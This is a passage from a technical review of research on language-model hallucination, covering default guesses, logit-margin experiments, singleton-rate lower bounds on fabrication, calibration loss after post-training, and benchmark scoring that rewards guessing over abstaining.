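In a rival account, the wrong answer doesn't depend on the question at all. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the fact that fine-tuning data include some questions the model can't answer. The model can't easily learn each of these answers, but it can still reduce its penalty by learning a single distribution of answers for all of them. The best such distribution is

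$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training penalty and $s_i$ is the answer or reward attached to example $i$. In ordinary fine-tuning, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is just the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this mix whenever it met an unfamiliar question later.

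Researchers tested the idea by training Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the right answers to all the questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the other, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both of the resulting models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

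On TriviaQA, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. A second model was trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, but with the answer assigned to questions at random. How often it answered "I don't know" didn't depend on how familiar the question was.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers, gave a similar result. In one version, a correct answer scored 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention scored −3. Guessing among four letters then scores −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining, and the model learned to guess. When abstaining had no penalty, it learned to abstain.

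This is good causal evidence, because the researchers changed only how they trained the model on unfamiliar questions. It shows that fine-tuning can control whether a model guesses or abstains, and even which letter it guesses. It shows much less about where a fabricated name comes from, because for TriviaQA Kang and colleagues counted only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Those counts don't show whether the wrong names were common in the fine-tuning data or belonged to neighbours.

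Models can also make default guesses without fine-tuning. The small transformers that Nichani and colleagues studied went through a stage of guessing the capitals of random countries during their initial training. The two accounts could plausibly be combined, with fine-tuning teaching the model to give a name and knowledge from pretraining determining which name.

### How the right answer loses

Whether the wrong answer comes from a neighbour or is a default guess, it has to score higher than the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined the moment when a model chooses the first token of its answer. They put 500 PopQA questions to eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights, then repeated the work with five Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion. The eight main models answered 14 to 28 per cent correctly. Six of them were base models, which have no instruction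 tuning, so instruction tuning can't have caused their wrong answers.

If $a$ is the right first token and $b$ is its strongest rival, the selection margin is the difference between their logits:

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

The right token is more probable than its rival if the margin is positive. At a margin of −1, the model gives the rival about 2.7 times the probability of the right token.

Ruscio and Thompson first asked whether the right token was detectable earlier in the network. They decoded the internal vectors in the middle layers and compared the right token with up to eight others, each the first token of the answer to another question of the same type. If the right token scored higher than all of these but the model still answered wrongly, they counted the failure as readable. They used three decoding methods and a control.

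| Decoding method | Readable share of failures, eight main models |
|---|---|
| Applying the model's own final step to the middle layers | 23–42% |
| The same, with a correction fitted to each layer | 33–43% |
| A probe trained to pick out right answers | 27–31% |
| The same probe trained on random labels (control) | 10–15% |

A token with no advantage would beat eight others 11 per cent of the time, and the control scored about the same. The trained probe exceeded the control by 14 to 21 percentage points. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of failures. The right answer therefore sometimes leaves a trace and still loses, but in most failures no single method could find one. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored most of the facts they failed to recall, but those models are much larger, and the test for storage gave them the original passage.

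The next experiment changed the internal vector $h$ just before the model chose its first token:

$$h' = h + (T - h \cdot u_a)\, u_a$$

Here $u_a$ is the direction of the right token's output vector, and $h \cdot u_a$ is the token's current support. The edit sets this support to $T$, the median level for questions the model answered correctly. The right token then won in 83 to 92 per cent of failures in the main models, and in 47 to 85 per cent in the Qwen3 models. Moving $h$ equally far in a random direction corrected at most 0.6 per cent of failures in the main models. Setting the rival token's support to a typical level, without adjusting the right token's, corrected 3 to 8 per cent.

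In most of the remaining failures, the original rival still scored higher than the right token after the edit. The rival's output vector partly overlaps with the right token's, so the edit changes the rival's score too. The researchers could calculate in advance when this would happen.

These repair rates are less impressive than they look, because the edit requires knowing the right answer and gives it as much support as a typical winner has. The same kind of edit would probably make many wrong answers win too. Readable failures were also no easier to repair. When Ruscio and Thompson paired them with unreadable failures that had similar margins, the readable ones recovered 7 to 16 points less often under the first decoding method. So a trace of the right answer in the middle layers doesn't mean that it almost won.

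A more informative test used questions that a model answered correctly in one format but wrongly in another, for example with "Q:" in place of "Question:". The researchers found 18 to 45 of these questions for each main model. They copied the internal vector from the successful version into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the network. This produced the right first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 per cent when the vector came from a different question. For these questions, the model had the necessary information, and a change of format was enough to determine whether it answered correctly.

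The margin can also show how much of the winner's lead comes from its popularity. Ruscio and Thompson calculated a baseline score for every token, its logit for the average internal vector across all 500 questions. In 67 to 82 per cent of failures, the winning rival had a higher baseline than the right answer. Common tokens tended to have higher baselines (correlation 0.50 to 0.57). But a token with a high baseline is more likely to be the strongest rival, so winning rivals would have some baseline advantage even if popularity had little to do with the error.

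When the researchers removed the part of the internal vector most closely related to token frequency, the right answer won in only 2 to 5 per cent of failures. Random changes of the same size corrected 0.5 to 2 per cent, and in the Qwen3 models removing the frequency component worked no better than a random change. Token frequency may favour a wrong answer, but removing that advantage is rarely enough for the right answer to win. The edit removes only one direction, however, so frequency could still influence the choice in other ways.

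These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, the code normalised the final vector twice, which distorted the scores. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their conclusion that some models fail because the right answer is weak and others because the rival is strong.

### A right start and a wrong ending

Correcting the first token usually doesn't correct the whole answer. When Ruscio and Thompson let the eight main models finish their answers after the edit, the full answer was correct for only 30.5 to 38 per cent of the original failures. The edit supports only that first token, which is often just part of a name, and the model generates the rest without help.

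Models also make this kind of error without any editing. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. In 16 to 47 per cent of these, the model had given a combined probability of at least 20 per cent to tokens that could begin the right answer. This share was higher in larger models. In about 80 per cent of such cases, the model started with one of these tokens and then went wrong. In one example, the model wrote "Adam Levine" when the right answer was Adam Smith.

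The model may have formed the answer "Adam Levine" by recombination, taking the first name from the right answer and the surname from a singer with the same first name. The result looks like a substitution because Adam Levine is a real person. Longer answers give the model more chances to switch partway from one answer to another, as in the corrupted references from *Predictable Confabulations*, where the model attributes a real paper to the wrong journal.

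The model may also never have favoured Adam Smith. "Adam" counts towards the right answer even if the model was going to answer Adam Levine from the start, so the 16 to 47 per cent probably overstates how often the right answer was a serious candidate. Yeom and colleagues also count an answer as wrong if it doesn't contain an accepted form of the name, so they could be counting some right answers in unusual forms as wrong.

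The remaining cases, in which the model starts with a token that doesn't fit the right answer, are less ambiguous. They made up 3 per cent of all wrong answers in the smallest Qwen model and 10 per cent in the largest Llama model.

Some of these losses occur because the right answer's probability is split among several possible first tokens, and have nothing to do with neighbours or fame. In one illustration, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its possible openings had a total probability of 50 per cent, mainly from "Saint" at 24 per cent, "C" at 13 and "St" at 12. The most probable single token was the rival "Mos", at 31 per cent, so a program that always picks the most probable token would choose it, even though the cathedral was more probable overall. According to Yeom and colleagues, this splitting is most pronounced in small models and base models.

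### Telling a neighbour from a popular answer

None of these studies can show what share of errors is due to neighbours and what share is due to popularity. The balance seems to depend on the type of question. Many basketball players share a birthplace, so a popular city is a sensible guess, and popularity could explain around half of the wrong birthplaces. Most film directors in the data are the correct answer for only a few films, and popularity explains little about the wrong directors. Neighbours might explain those errors, but nobody has tested this.

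The two causes are hard to separate because popular entities are also likely neighbours. They appear in many contexts, so a model has more chances to associate them with any given subject. In the associative memory, a famous person with an overlap of 0.3 can also contribute more to an answer's score than an obscure one with an overlap of 0.9, because training has stored facts about the famous person more strongly.

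Researchers could first check whether each wrong answer is the right answer for one of the people whose representations in the model are closest to the subject's. They could then compare how often this happens with how often the wrong answers are right for equally popular people chosen at random. But these neighbours often share the subject's nationality or profession, so a model that guesses a Greek city for anyone with a Greek name would seem to be copying from neighbours even if it wasn't.

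A better experiment would train a model from scratch on invented people and control both causes. Each rare person would have one neighbour with a similar name, as in the invented-city experiment of Kaplan and colleagues. The neighbour's birthplace would be uncommon in the data overall, while another city would be common among people with unrelated names. The researchers would record which city the model gives as the rare person's birthplace.

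Researchers would also train a second model after swapping the neighbour's birthplace with that of an unrelated person, which leaves every city as common as before. If the wrong answers change to the neighbour's new city, the neighbour caused them. If they stay the same, they are default guesses. For example, the first model might name the neighbour's original city in 15 per cent of its wrong answers and the second in only 3 per cent, so the neighbour would account for about 12 percentage points. If each city had a two-word name, with the words reused in different combinations, the same experiment would reveal recombination, because swapping one source would change only one word of the wrong answer.

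## Why facts with no pattern produce errors even without blending

Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Other facts about Kalai wouldn't have helped, because a birthday doesn't follow from a person's name, job or resemblance to other people. A model that hasn't learned the date can only guess or abstain, even if its internal vectors keep every person perfectly separate.

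A model can therefore fabricate some facts even without nearby training examples. The resulting theory gives a minimum error rate, which depends on how many facts of a given kind are missing from the training text.

### Estimating the missing facts

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a text is missing, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two obscure people once each. If we remove one mention at random, the remaining nine will lack that birthday only if it was one of the two that appear once, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The share of mentions whose birthday appears only once, called the singleton rate, is therefore an estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of a birthday not yet in the text. Statisticians call this chance the missing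 mass. With a million mentions, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99 per cent confidence, however unevenly the mentions are spread.

The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. Two of the four people in the example appear once, but the rate is only 20 per cent.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to set a lower limit on fabrication. They considered facts that follow no rule, such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". To make the limit as hard to avoid as possible, they assumed ideal conditions: all the training text is true, the world doesn't change, each document contains at most one such fact, and the model writes freely, with no questions that could mislead it.

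Kalai and Vempala also assumed that the model is calibrated over whole statements rather than single words. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, have well-calibrated word probabilities but still produce mostly gibberish. Kalai and Vempala's definition groups all statements that the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each group equals that group's share of real text.

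Suppose that 20 per cent of the lunches people will write about are missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It can't shift the probability to familiar lunches, because familiar lunches are so few that any group containing both kinds consists almost entirely of unseen ones. Among the unseen statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones and nothing distinguishes them, so nearly all of the 20 per cent goes to false statements. With 99 per cent probability,

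$$\text{fabrication rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the singleton rate (Kalai and Vempala call singletons monofacts), $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false statements of this kind, and $n$ is the number of training documents. If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes.

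Kalai and Vempala also showed that the lower limit on the fabrication rate cannot be much higher in general. They described a simple program that memorises every fact in the training text. It outputs a random unseen statement at the singleton rate and a memorised fact the rest of the time. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its fabrication rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

This program perfectly recalls every fact it saw once (the singletons), so all its errors concern facts it never saw. The singletons are used only to estimate how many unseen facts there are. A real model that also forgets singletons can make further errors, which the limit doesn't include.

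### Turning a language model into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues later derived the same limit with a more general argument, which allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". The argument starts from a classification problem called "Is it valid?", in which each statement must be labeled valid or not. Half the test items are true statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training distribution, and half are plausible false statements chosen uniformly at random.

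Any language model can do this task without further training. One looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement and labels it valid if the probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is about 0.27 per cent, which is what each wrong date would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over them. The model's own error rate then satisfies

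$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

On the left, err is the probability that the model produces a false statement. On the right, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items the classifier labels wrongly, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold with the share of real text that does.

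The factor of 2 comes from the classifier's mistakes on each side of the threshold. When it accepts a false statement, the model gave that statement a probability above $1/|E|$. The statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. When the classifier rejects true statements, the model gave each of them too little probability. But a calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as real text does. The true statements there can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, so the rest must go to false ones.

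Suppose the classifier mislabels 10 per cent of items, each person has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, and $\delta$ is 0.02. The model's error rate is then at least $0.20 - 0.003 - 0.02$, or about 18 per cent. A model with no information about a birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability. Each date then falls just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong on half the items. With $\delta$ at zero, the bound is 99.725 per cent, almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364 in 365, or 99.726 per cent.

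Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, multiplying all the probabilities above it by a single factor and then rescaling the total to 100 per cent would lower the training penalty. Training adjusts the model to lower this penalty, so a flexible model should end with little of this imbalance.

For facts with no pattern, they then replace the classifier's error rate with the singleton rate, sr. With 99 per cent probability,

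$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$ and $N$ is the number of training examples. In their illustration, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20 per cent of them wrong. The formula gives slightly less, and how much less depends on the amount of data. With perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is 18 per cent, but with a million it is under 8 per cent, and with ten thousand there is no guarantee at all. The true error rate could easily be about 20 per cent in each case, because the formula allows for unlucky samples.

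### Films and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. Their simplest models learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, a genre and a year. They drew the number of copies of each record from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few records very many copies. Changing the distribution's shape let them vary the singleton rate from almost 0 to 100 per cent.

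The models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Their fabrication rate rose roughly in a straight line with the singleton rate, from about 0 to about 50 per cent. In the theory, the minimum fabrication rate is the singleton rate minus miscalibration. Miscalibration rose as well, so the fabrication rate could be only half the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns didn't try to turn this bound into an exact formula, since the coefficients varied a lot between models and datasets.

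These results support the prediction about rates, but they don't show that errors occur without blending. A bigram model can only join pairs of items it has seen together. It can go from *Dune: Part Two* to its director, Denis Villeneuve, and then to the genre of another Villeneuve film, so every false record it produces recombines true ones. A higher singleton rate also means more distinct records among the 10,000, which gives the model more places to switch from one record to another and could explain part of the rise in fabrication.

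The more realistic test used invented biographies with seven details each, including a birth date, a college and an employer. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on sets of these biographies with singleton rates between 15.5 and 99.8 per cent. The models again fabricated less, and they learned faster, when fewer biographies appeared only once.

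The researchers then deliberately made the models miscalibrated, which should lower the minimum fabrication rate. They trained T5-Small normally on data with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent. For the final third of training, they repeated a random 5 per cent of the examples ten times each, so these made up roughly a third of what the model saw. Fabrication fell by about 40 per cent. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular detail stayed about the same, though with ordinary training it would have kept improving slightly.

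The best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model.

| Models | Repetition at the end | Repetition at the start | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Less fabrication | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | More fabrication | 8–10% less fabrication | Little or no change |

The theory doesn't predict this difference. The bound includes miscalibration only as a total, so fabrication can fall when miscalibration rises, but doesn't have to. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by making the model more confident about some facts, so it samples less often from the uncertain statements where true and false look alike. This explanation fits T5 better than GPT-2, but GPT-2 is more like today's chatbots because both write strictly from left to right.

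Repetition also reduced fabrication only in free writing, where the model chooses its subject. A model that keeps writing about the people in 500 often-repeated biographies will make fewer mistakes without having learned any more about the other people. Miao and Kearns warn of this side effect and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

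### Fewer errors or more variety

Separate theoretical work examines whether a model can avoid false output without becoming this narrow. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, frame the problem as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must output a new string. The algorithm gets no feedback on its outputs, and it wins if they are all valid from some point on.

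Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the algorithm can always win, even with an infinite list of candidate languages, as long as the candidates can be numbered. It doesn't have to identify the language the adversary picked, a task that Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier to be impossible for most interesting lists. Suppose there are two candidates, the language of all strings and the language of all even-length strings. After a thousand even-length strings, the algorithm still can't tell which language it is seeing, but it can safely output another even-length string.

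*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises the general algorithm, which keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit every string revealed so far, each contained in the one before. It outputs a new string from the narrowest candidate it has reached. Eventually the true language joins the chain, and every later candidate lies inside it, so all further output is valid. The algorithm fabricates early on because its candidates are too broad, and later avoids errors by drawing on ever narrower parts of the language.

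Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better algorithm could be both accurate and complete. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that this is impossible for most collections of languages. They required the set of strings the model can produce to eventually match the set of unseen valid strings exactly. If a model achieved this, one could identify the language by testing strings against the model's possible outputs, but Gold and Angluin had shown that identifying the language is impossible. The proof needs a way to check whether a model can produce a given string, and Kalavasis and colleagues showed that such a check always exists for programs that write one token at a time. For models whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing, the result holds even if they are allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings.

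Partial coverage is easier. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) measures breadth as the share of the language that an algorithm ever produces, and shows that this share can be zero for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), the best possible guarantee for every numbered list is one half, and a better algorithm achieves it. The share is an average over longer and longer stretches of a ranking of the valid strings. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that good coverage elsewhere can therefore hide arbitrarily large regions in which the algorithm produces almost nothing, and that the conflict with accuracy remains on a measure that is sensitive to such holes.

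These results show that the conflict arises even for languages with rules to discover, but they have little to do with how often chatbots fabricate, because they concern what a model can ever produce, however rarely. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so an ordinary language model that samples from its full distribution counts as fabricating even if it fabricates only once in a trillion answers. The results also describe what happens eventually and give no error rate for a finite amount of text.

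Kalavasis and colleagues found that a model could have both accuracy and full breadth if its training included invalid strings labelled as such. They say this suggests that feedback after pretraining could be important. A model would learn much less from each example of such feedback when the facts have no pattern, because telling it that Kalai wasn't born on 1 January still leaves 364 possible dates.

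### What the minimum depends on

The numerical bounds on fabrication rates need strong assumptions. Kalai and Vempala's simplest version assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in real text. *Innovation* (2026) drops the frequency assumption. The error term then grows with the number of training documents, and the bound becomes uninformative once that number exceeds $|U|/K - 1$, where $|U|$ is the number of unseen statements and $K$ limits how many statements can be true. With one true birthday for every 365 possible dates, this happens after at most 364 documents.

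Even with both assumptions, the original bound is useless for birthdays at 99 per cent confidence. The ratio of true to false statements is 1 to 364, so the term with the factor of 300 subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The bound works for lunches because there are far more false possibilities. Kalai and colleagues reduced the subtracted term for birthdays to 2/364, or about half a point, by assuming that the right answer to each question is chosen independently and uniformly at random.

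Birthdays come close to satisfying that assumption, but many other facts don't. A person's name often hints at their country, for example, so blending examples of similar people would lower the error rate. If a model could guess the country correctly for 60 per cent of people missing from the training text, it would be wrong about only the other 40 per cent.

The bound also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. A genealogist may ask mostly about people whom the text never mentions, so a singleton rate of 20 per cent is little help in predicting the error rate on those questions.

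The bounds apply only to calibrated models, which in practice means base models. Kalai and colleagues state that fabrication is inevitable only for these. They point out that anyone could build a system that never fabricates by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't have the same effect, because a calibrated model gives that answer only as often as it appears in the text. Suppose that texts about the birthdays of little-known people contain the date 95 per cent of the time and "I don't know" the other 5 per cent. A model that always abstains on birthdays it hasn't learned never fabricates one, but it isn't calibrated. "I don't know" is the only answer above its threshold, with a probability of 100 per cent in the model and 5 per cent in the text, so $\delta$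 is 0.95. The classifier rejects every true date and mislabels 47.5 per cent of items. Twice that rate is 0.95, and subtracting $\delta$ leaves a minimum error rate of zero.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can trivially avoid fabricating by abstaining on every question, so it should also be judged by how many questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly. Ideally, a model would answer only for the birthdays in its training text, and for all of them, which requires it to recognise which ones it has learned. Developers could train for this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of tests discourages it by rewarding guessing.

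### How often and which answer

When the training text doesn't contain a person's birthday, a model that guesses will be wrong 364 times in 365, whether it copies the birthday of a similar person, picks a popular date such as 1 January or chooses at random. The statistical account explains this error rate, which comes from the missing information. Blending and the popularity of dates can affect which wrong date the model gives. Separating the internal vectors of similar people would therefore change the wrong answers but not make them rarer.

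The missing mass can't explain errors on facts that the training text contains, because Kalai and Vempala's memorising program gets all of these facts right. Yet such errors are common. Examples include Gemini 3 Pro's failures to recall stored facts and chatbots' invented publications. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause of the invented publications, and interference between similar facts is another.

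The classification bound also covers these errors, because a model can misclassify a statement when it represents the available information badly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases. The inputs therefore overlap completely, and if the two prompts are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. So the bound is compatible with blending, and only the version based on singletons applies without it.

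Errors from missing information and errors from interference need different remedies. Suppose a model answers all of 100 birthday questions and gets 30 wrong, and 20 of the questions are about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. About 20 of the errors come from missing information, and only more text, a search or abstention can prevent them. Interference could cause at most the other 10. To find out how many it does cause, researchers could train models on the same invented birthdays but vary how similar the names are. The singleton rate would stay the same, so any change in the error rate would have to come from the names.

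Neither account explains why DeepSeek-V3 gave a date at all. The prompt told it to answer only if it knew, so abstaining was acceptable, but it gave three different birthdays without any sign of doubt.

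## Why the fabricated answer sounds certain

DeepSeek-V3's three different answers for Kalai's birthday all sounded certain, but the model can't have given any of the dates a very high probability. If one date had a probability of 95 per cent, three attempts would produce three different dates less than 1 per cent of the time.

Confidence in a language model can mean token probability, stated confidence or tone. Token probability is what the softmax assigns to the words of an answer. A program can read it, but most users never see it. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. A reply of "90 per cent" is itself a string of tokens, and nothing forces it to match the probability of the answer. Tone is whether the prose hedges. A model learns its tone from writers who mostly knew the dates they wrote down and so stated them without hedging. The model therefore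 usually states a date the same way, whether its probability is 99 per cent or 2 per cent.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by post-training it, first on example conversations (instruction tuning) and then usually on judgements of which answers are better. Post-training tends to make token probabilities less reliable. A 2023 chart from OpenAI, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

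The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 70 of them are right, that group is off by 20 points.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the calibration of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The base models' confidence was off by 6 points on average. The instruction-tuned versions were off by 19 points with the same prompt and by 22 in the usual chat format, even though accuracy rose by about 5 points in total.

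Free-form questions are closer to what people ask chatbots. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 22,267 of them to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 14 billion weights each. They counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95 per cent. For each model, the table shows the number of these confident errors and the share of all answers at that confidence level that were wrong.

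| Model | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 10 → 38 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 4 → 40 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 2 → 26 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 2 → 26 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 7 → 37 points |

In a calibrated model, no more than about 5 per cent of these answers should be wrong. All five base models meet that standard, but none of the tuned models do. On PopQA, the confident errors were most common for obscure subjects, those with between ten and ten thousand Wikipedia page views a month.

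The averaging makes some answers look more certain than they are. Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which, unlike the overall probability, doesn't shrink just because an answer is long. A ten-token answer with a mean of 95 per cent has an overall probability of only about 60 per cent, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If a chatbot puts a name in a sentence of easily predicted words, the answer can count as nearly certain even though the name itself had a probability close to 50 per cent.

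The paper also attributes most of the increase to the changed weights and little of it to the chat format, but its own counts don't support this. In a separate comparison, the Mistral-7B base model made 63 confident errors, while the tuned model made 1,630 in the chat format and 864 when prompted like the base model. Removing the chat format therefore removed about half of the increase. It removed about two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the format mattered much less, perhaps because they read the answer from a single letter. But even without the chat format, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so both studies found that post-training itself does harm.

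A common training method, direct preference optimization, may be one reason. It shows the model a preferred answer and a rejected one, and lowers the penalty as the gap between their probabilities widens. The penalty never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the gap even when the model has no knowledge to support the preferred answer. Huang and colleagues capped the gap, with a lower cap where the model was less certain. In long training runs on Mistral-7B, this cut confident errors by up to 35 per cent compared with the standard method. Five remedies that don't change the model's weights, including asking it to check its answer, removed at most about 8 per cent of confident errors when required to keep nearly all the correct answers.

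### Asking a model how sure it is

In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, stated confidence was even less reliable than token probability. They showed the models the four options for each MMLU question one at a time and asked for the percentage probability that each was right. The calibration error averaged 39 points for the base models and 61 for the tuned models in the chat format. Because only one option in four is right, a model that gave the answer "86 per cent" every time would also have a calibration error of 61 points.

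The tuned models rated an answer as more likely to be right when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 18 points when the models gave percentages and 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. The researchers had inserted the answers into the conversation, including ones the models would never have chosen, so the bias depends on where an answer appears rather than who produced it. An easy improvement may be to paste the answer back as the user's own before asking the model how likely it is to be right.

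Another remedy is to compare a model's reported confidence with its record on some test questions and adjust the confidence to match. On SimpleQA, *BAS* (2026) reports that this typically reduced the calibration error from between 60 and 90 points to low single digits. But the adjustment doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 95 per cent confidence for every answer and is right 10 per cent of the time, the adjusted figure is 10 per cent for every answer, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

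### Why a guess never scores below an abstention

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to tests, since developers train for what the tests measure and few tests measure calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess scores $p$ points on average, which is never less than the 0 for abstaining. Even a randomly guessed birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for abstaining.

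Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. It scores 70 if it abstains when it doesn't know and about 73 if it always guesses. The guessing version also produces about 27 fabrications, but it ranks higher on accuracy.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. With a penalty of $\lambda$ points, a guess earns on average

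$$p - (1-p)\lambda$$

This is above zero only if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, one sets $t = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and solves for the penalty:

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 75 per cent, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model with 60 per cent confidence loses 0.6 points on average by answering, while a model with 80 per cent confidence gains 0.2.

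Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in the question. Otherwise, whether a model that often abstains ranks above one that usually guesses could depend on a penalty missing from the question. They doubt that extra tests for hallucination would help much while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

In the earlier experiment, a model learned to guess or abstain according to the points on offer, which supports the part of this argument about training. There is less direct evidence that public benchmarks have this effect on commercial models, because developers rarely publish what they reward. Stating a threshold also works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A quarter of the tuned Mistral-7B's confident answers were wrong, so with a penalty of 9 it would lose an average of about 1.5 points on each one.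 A model that was right as often as 95 per cent confidence implies would gain half a point.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

A model can abstain at the right time only if it has some internal sign that it lacks the answer. There is good evidence for a related sign of whether the name in the question is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler features. Some features were active for films, cities, songs and sports players that the model could recall facts about, and others for ones it couldn't.

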